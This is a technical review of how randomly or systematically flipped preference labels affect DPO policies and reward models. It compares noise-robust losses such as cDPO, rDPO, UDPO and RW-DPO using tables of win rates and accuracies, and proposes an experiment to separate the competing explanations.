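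| Flip rate | DPO, Llama 2 7B, HH_Golden | Reward model for PPO, Llama 2 7B, HH_Golden | DPO, phi-2, HH_Golden | DPO, phi-2, OASST1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 93.2% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 92.7% | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 90.2% | 73.1% | 58.4% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.4% |

These figures, which Kong and colleagues call winning rates, measure how often the learned reward favours the preferred response in the test set. No judge compared new responses, and every run included flips, so the experiment can't show whether random flips would also sharply lower the win rate on HH_Golden.

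The first two columns show that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the accuracy of a separate reward model are poor substitutes for each other. Between 10% and 40% flips, DPO's accuracy fell by 39 points and the separate model's by 10, with the same base model and data. DPO's accuracy doesn't always fall so fast. Between 10% and 30% flips, it fell by 8.5 points in Kong and colleagues' runs on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations, but by only 0.2 in Luo and colleagues' two-pass runs on a dataset of similar size. Both groups trained added weights instead of the whole network, but Kong and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times as high, which would make it easier to memorize wrong labels.

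The UltraFeedback results from Xu and colleagues are harder to use. Pythia's win rate fell until 20% of the labels were reversed, then rose to 64.4% at 40%, even though accuracy was then close to chance. The first drop, from 67.0% to 60.1%, doesn't isolate the effect of the flips, because the run without flips used all 61,100 pairs, while the others used a filtered set of 42,400 with the closest pairs removed. The judge's instructions also gave harmlessness the highest priority, but most UltraFeedback labels reward other qualities, so the win rate may have reflected something the labels hardly affect.

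### Win rate lost per point of accuracy

Three of the studies measured both accuracy and win rate at more than one flip rate:

| Experiment | Change in flip rate | Accuracy lost | Win rate lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, two passes | 0% to 10% | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Luo and colleagues, two passes | 0% to 20% | 1.9 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Luo and colleagues, two passes | 0% to 30% | 1.4 | 15.5 | 11 |
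| Luo and colleagues, one pass | 0% to 30% | −1.2 | 11.4 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic-Helpful | 0% to 20% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic-Helpful | 0% to 40% | 8.1 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 20% to 40% | 8.9 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 20% to 40% | 9.3 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 0% to 10% | 5.4 | 53.0 | 9.8 |

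In this sense, amplification occurs at modest flip rates with random flips, since the two-pass ratios at 10% and 20% are both well above 1. But these ratios are unstable because their denominators are only one or two points. In the one-pass runs, accuracy rose slightly while the win rate fell by 11 points, so there is no ratio of losses. Where accuracy fell by 8 points or more, the losses in accuracy and win rate were about equal.

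Win rate can change much more than accuracy even without flipped labels. When Luo and colleagues gave the clean-trained policy its second pass, accuracy rose by 2.0 points and win rate by 12.2, a ratio of about 6. In their setting, accuracy responds little to changes that strongly affect the judge's verdicts.

One reason may be that accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward margin, while the win rate depends on how far the policy has moved. At the start of DPO every margin is zero, so every label has equal weight in the gradient, and flipping 30% of labels reduces the net push to 40% of its strength. A policy trained on noisy labels could therefore rank responses nearly as well as a clean-trained one while having moved much less. The win rate lost after one pass would then be due to slow learning. Luo and colleagues do not report the KL divergence of their policies, which would show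 whether the noise-trained ones moved less.

### Flip rates below 10%

For language models, the lowest non-zero flip rate Luo and colleagues used was 10%, and most of the other experiments started at 20%. Of the experiments in the main table, only the 2024 Google experiment went down to 5%, and its exact win rates are not given.

Estimates for smaller flip rates require interpolation. If losses grow at least in proportion to the flip rate, as they roughly do in most of these experiments, reversing 5% of the labels should lower a DPO policy's win rate against a clean-trained opponent by no more than about 2 points. Reversing 1% should lower it by less than half a point.

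Measuring effects of that size would take many repeated runs. If training runs vary by about a point, as they did for Luo and colleagues, then detecting a 2-point loss at two standard errors takes two runs at each flip rate, and detecting a 1-point loss takes eight.

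## What corrected training losses show about the cause

Several research groups have changed the DPO loss to reduce the harm from wrong labels. Each change corrects a different fault, so the resulting scores are evidence of what lowered the win rate. If the win rate recovers when a policy is trained on the same flipped labels with a changed loss, the labels still contained the information the policy needed, and training with the ordinary loss did not extract it. In the 2024 Google experiment, raising β and increasing dropout generally did not help, while filtering out close pairs helped unless the errors were random.

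### Four ways to treat a suspect label

Let Δ be the reward margin in favour of the labelled winner, so the DPO loss is −log σ(Δ). Let ε be the flip rate the developer assumes, which may differ from the true rate η.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing. It treats every label as slightly doubtful:

L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

Label smoothing with parameter ε stops the policy from becoming too confident about any one pair, because the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). But on average it has the same effect as flipping an additional fraction ε of the labels, so it shrinks the margins further than the label noise already does.

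rDPO, the altered loss from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues whose formula appeared with the averaging argument, subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it. On average, this restores the margins to their full size. But rDPO doesn't identify which labels are wrong. On a flipped pair, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction harder than DPO does, and it relies on the correct labels to outweigh the mistake.

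Wang and colleagues call their loss unbiased direct preference optimization (UDPO):

L_UDPO = −log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label when a share ε of labels is flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same probability in 2024 and called it biased, because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. The name UDPO refers instead to the loss having its minimum at the correct margin when ε is right.

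Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair its own weight w between 0 and 1:

L_RW = −log[w σ(Δ) + (1 − w) σ(−Δ)] + penalty(w)

RW-DPO uses a label as given when its weight w is 1, ignores it when w is ½, and reverses it when w is 0. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls, then levels off, so RW-DPO lowers a label's weight only when the policy contradicts the label clearly enough. It measures how clear a contradiction is by dividing each margin by a measure of the margins' typical spread. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy.

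The losses differ most on pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up (the negative of its gradient), assuming ε = 20%. For RW-DPO, it also assumes a typical spread of 1 and the settings used in the language model experiment.

| Loss | Policy strongly disagrees (Δ = −3) | No opinion (Δ = 0) | Policy strongly agrees (Δ = 3) |
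|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| UDPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| RW-DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

UDPO and RW-DPO give almost no weight to a label that the policy strongly contradicts, so they should prevent the policy from memorizing errors. They may also give almost no weight to correct labels that the policy hasn't learned yet.

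### Scores with GPT-5 as the judge

Wang and colleagues compared three of these losses with DPO on two models and two datasets. Each cell gives the win rate against the SFT model at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%:

| Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |
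| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 | 72.8, 70.1, 59.3 | 78.8, 72.9, 68.1 | 83.4, 81.2, 73.0 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 | 67.2, 60.5, 51.9 | 84.3, 72.4, 70.2 | 84.6, 83.0, 71.3 |

With Llama on HH, UDPO trained with 40% of the labels flipped did as well as DPO trained on the original labels. Much of the performance DPO lost to the flipped labels in that setting was therefore recoverable, which means its loss function caused part of the drop.

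UDPO's advantage is less clear after accounting for its higher win rates on unflipped labels. The odds conversion from the previous section estimates how often each policy would beat one trained with the same loss on unflipped labels. At a 20% flip rate, the estimate is 46% to 49% for UDPO, compared with 40% or 41% for DPO. At 40%, it is 31% to 38% for UDPO and 28% to 33% for DPO. UDPO removed most of the damage from 20% flips but little of the damage from 40%, and much of its lead at 40% was already present without flips. The averaging argument predicts something similar, since no loss function can restore information lost from the labels, and 40% flips destroy far more of it than 20% flips do.

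Wang and colleagues used human judges in only one setting, Qwen on HH with 40% of preference labels flipped. The human judges gave UDPO a 5-point lead over DPO, while GPT-5 gave it a 9-point lead on the same 100 prompts.

### Better rankings or larger margins

Wang and colleagues also applied the three corrections to reward models and tested them with best-of-20. This makes a useful comparison, because best-of-20 depends only on a reward model's rankings, while a DPO policy also depends on the size of the margins. Averaging over the four combinations of model and dataset gives these gains over the ordinary loss, in points of win rate:

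| Correction | Reward models at 0%, 20%, 40% flips | DPO policies at 0%, 20%, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.5, −0.3, 1.7 | −3.0, −1.7, 0.1 |
| Debiased loss (rDPO) | −1.1, 1.4, 3.0 | 7.5, 9.9, 15.4 |
| Unbiased loss (UDPO) | 2.3, 4.4, 8.5 | 9.6, 15.3, 17.1 |

The debiased loss barely improved the reward models' choices but greatly improved the policies. This is probably because it enlarged the margins without improving the rankings much, and DPO's policies had been changing too little during training. The result supports the view that slow learning is one cause of lost win rate. However, the comparison between reward models and policies is imperfect because DPO trains a text generator, which can fail in ways that a reward model can't.

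The unbiased loss improved the reward models' rankings, and the improvement grew with the flip rate. These models made three passes over the data, enough to memorize some wrong labels, and a loss that ignores contradicted labels would prevent that. Even so, at 40% flips the reward models gained only half as much as the policies.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues separate errors in ranking from errors in the size of margins. They fitted a linear model to simulated comparisons with 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random. The angle between the fitted and true preferences, which determines every ranking, was 0.383 radians with DPO's loss, 0.383 with rDPO's and 0.378 with RW-DPO's. The relative error, which also counts margins of the wrong size, fell from 0.632 with DPO to 0.406 with rDPO and 0.381 with RW-DPO. When flips are random and the data are this simple, the corrections fix the size of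 the margins and leave the rankings almost unchanged.

### Why corrected losses gain without any flips

At a 0% flip rate, UDPO beats DPO by 5 to 14 points in all four comparisons. Natural noise could explain part of this lead, particularly on HH, where perhaps a quarter of the labels are wrong.

This explanation fits the largest gains, which came on TL;DR, less well. IPO, another relative of DPO, scored 86.5% there with Llama and no flipped labels, level with UDPO and 14 points above DPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (Δ − ½)² in the form Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give, so labels the policy disagrees with more have a stronger effect on training. IPO doesn't try to discount wrong labels, yet it gained as much as UDPO, which was designed to do so. That suggests the DPO baseline was badly configured for this dataset.

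Tuning probably explains little of any improvement over DPO. Wang and colleagues tried three values of each method's constant for cDPO, rDPO and UDPO at every flip rate. If they used the test prompts to pick the best value, chance would have raised its score by about a point. cDPO would have had the same advantage, but it did no better than DPO.

A more serious possibility is that UDPO makes a larger policy update. Wang and colleagues tried setting a to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which assumes flip rates of 29% to 44%, even for data with no added flips. They prove that assuming too high a rate is harmless if every pair has one indisputably correct answer, but real annotators disagree. With a = 0.8, UDPO pushes the margin towards infinity on any pair where more than 56% of labels favour the same response. If 60% of annotators prefer A, DPO settles at a margin of 0.41, while UDPO keeps increasing it.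 The resulting policy could score higher simply because it favours the same responses more strongly.

### RW-DPO against a clean-trained policy

Luo and colleagues tested cDPO, rDPO, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO against the same clean-trained DPO policy as before, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. In PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues treat each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied and mix the corresponding losses.

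| Loss | Win rate after one pass, at 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% flips | Win rate after two passes, same flip rates | Reward accuracy after two passes, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8, 33.6, 30.1, 26.4 | 50.0, 45.9, 41.7, 34.5 | 65.3% |
| cDPO | Not tested at 0%; 32.7, 29.5, 25.7 | Not tested at 0%; 43.9, 36.6, 29.9 | 66.9% |
| rDPO | Not tested at 0%; 34.1, 30.1, 26.8 | Not tested at 0%; 49.4, 46.6, 40.0 | 64.3% |
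| PLC-DPO | 48.5, 44.8, 40.2, 32.6 | 53.8, 53.7, 54.2, 54.0 | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 48.8, 46.2, 40.1, 31.6 | 52.8, 53.4, 53.7, 55.1 | 61.2% |

After two passes, RW-DPO beat the clean-trained policy at every flip rate, even though it missed most of the wrong labels. It reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. No weight could fall below 0.54 in these runs, so it never reversed a label. Discarding all the pairs whose weight it reduced would have lowered the flip rate only from 30% to 26%. Judging by DPO's own scores, that drop would add about 3 points of win rate, but RW-DPO gained more than 20.

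PLC-DPO is stronger evidence for the same point. According to Luo and colleagues, it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and correct pairs, yet matched RW-DPO's win rate. They calculated the spread from the finished policy, so it may not describe the corrections earlier in training. The success of the two methods can't depend on finding the flipped labels.

Both methods may work largely by moving the policy further from the reference model. With no flipped labels, RW-DPO reached a 48.8% win rate after one pass, 11 points above DPO and almost the level DPO reached after two. Natural noise can't plausibly explain that lead, because if 6% of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong, as Pan and colleagues estimate, the errors should lower DPO's win rate by only 2 or 3 points. Luo and colleagues also observe that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes the remaining margins grow. To test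 this explanation, one could train ordinary DPO on the flipped labels with a lower β or more passes until its KL divergence matches RW-DPO's, and then compare the win rates.

The one-pass results for DPO, cDPO and rDPO also fit this account. With β = 0.01, the margins stay near zero early in training, where the three losses differ only by a constant factor. The adaptive optimizers that most developers use largely cancel such factors, which would explain why the three scored within about a point of each other. rDPO pulled ahead and cDPO fell behind only in the second pass.

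With 30% of labels flipped, the policies' order by reward accuracy was nearly the reverse of their order by win rate. The cDPO policy had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, while RW-DPO's accuracy was nearly 6 points lower and its win rate was 25 points higher.

A second training pass raised DPO's win rate by 8 to 12 points at every flip rate, and RW-DPO's by 23 points at 30% flips, so more training did not compound the errors here. Two passes of DPO are only mild optimization, though.

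### Scores that rise with the flip rate

RW-DPO's win rate rose from 52.8% to 55.1% as the flip rate went from 0% to 30%. Random errors should not improve a policy, so the rise suggests that the results are imprecise. The three runs at 30% had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is enough to explain the 2.3-point rise.

The runs by Wang and colleagues contain similar oddities. With Llama on HH, adding 20% flips raised rDPO's score by 1.3 points and IPO's by 3.7. Differences of 3 or 4 points between their methods may mean little, because each result is a single score and the constants were chosen separately at each flip rate. The gaps of 10 points or more between UDPO and DPO are too large and consistent to dismiss this way.

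### The limit on spotting a flipped label

There is a limit to what any method can learn about a single label. Luo and colleagues consider a pair with a known true margin d and one label, which is equally likely to have been flipped or left alone. They prove that even the best possible test decides wrongly with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|)

The chance that a label favors the worse response falls from 50% for a tie to 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Such a label can be an honest minority opinion, which is common when the two responses are close in quality.

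At realistic flip rates, an unexpected label is even weaker evidence of a flip. By Bayes' rule, with 10% of labels flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin of 1 has a 23% chance of being a flip. That chance exceeds 50% only when the margin is above log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n, or about 10 for the 19,852 pairs in this experiment. At that margin, fewer than one annotator in 20,000 would prefer the lower-scoring response.

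A developer therefore can't correct the labels on close pairs by inspecting them one at a time. Collecting several labels for each pair or pooling evidence from similar pairs would help. If noise does harm mainly by erasing fine distinctions, methods that correct individual labels should recover little of the lost win rate. RW-DPO recovered all of it, which is evidence against that explanation unless the gain came from a larger policy update and hid damage to the fine distinctions.

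One result does fit the limit. When Wang and colleagues concentrated the flips on pairs with similar reward scores, Qwen's UDPO win rate on HH was 77.9% at 20% flips and 68.0% at 40%, compared with 81.2% and 73.0% when the flips were uniform. DPO did about equally well with both kinds of flips, so concentrating the errors on close pairs weakened the correction rather than the ordinary loss.

Flips that follow a rule are easier to undo. Xu and colleagues' method amounts to UDPO with a separate flip probability for each pair, which a small model estimates from features of the two responses. On HH_Golden, where reversing 10% of labels by a rule had cut DPO's win rate to 34.1%, their method scored 88.9%. The test favoured the method, because its features were response lengths and the flipping rule also used length. Corrections that assume one flip rate for all pairs gave inconsistent results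 on the same data. When flips increased from 10% to 20%, cDPO's win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.3%, while rDPO's fell from 82.8% to 53.6%.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies everything that the explanations disagree about. An experiment that did so would start with responses labelled by a gold reward model, so that the 0% run is truly clean, and would cross four factors:

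- **Flip rate:** 0%, 10%, 20% and 40%.
- **Pairs flipped:** random pairs, the closest pairs, pairs of two excellent responses, or pairs chosen by a rule such as length, with the same number of flips in each case.
- **Optimization pressure:** several matched levels of KL divergence from the SFT model.
- **Opponent:** the SFT model, a clean-trained policy at the same KL divergence, and a much stronger model.

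The number of excellent pairs would have to be large enough to supply the flips, which means sampling extra responses from a strong model. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Random errors average out | Random flips at rate η cost about as much as keeping only (1 − 2η)² of the clean labels |
| Accuracy hides the damage | The reward's correlation with true quality predicts the win rate at every level of KL divergence |
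| Optimization compounds errors | At a fixed flip rate, the gap between clean- and noise-trained policies keeps widening as KL divergence rises |
| Noise erases fine distinctions | Random flips cost most against the strong opponent, and flipping excellent pairs reproduces that pattern |
| Noise slows learning | The gap seen after equal training disappears at equal KL divergence |

More than one of these results could appear because the explanations are partly compatible. Running each policy method with both an ordinary and a corrected loss would also show whether the corrections still help when the policies have moved equally far.

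Much of this needs only modest compute. The flip rates and choices of pairs make 13 training sets, or 39 runs with three seeds per set. Saved checkpoints supply the levels of KL divergence, and changing the opponent only requires more judging. A two-pass RW-DPO run took Luo and colleagues 3.2 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so 39 DPO runs of that size would take about five days on the same card.

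Testing whether errors compound also requires a method that searches for high scores. Best-of-n needs the least compute, and n determines the KL divergence regardless of the reward model. PPO would need more compute, but the clearest late decline in quality so far occurred under PPO.
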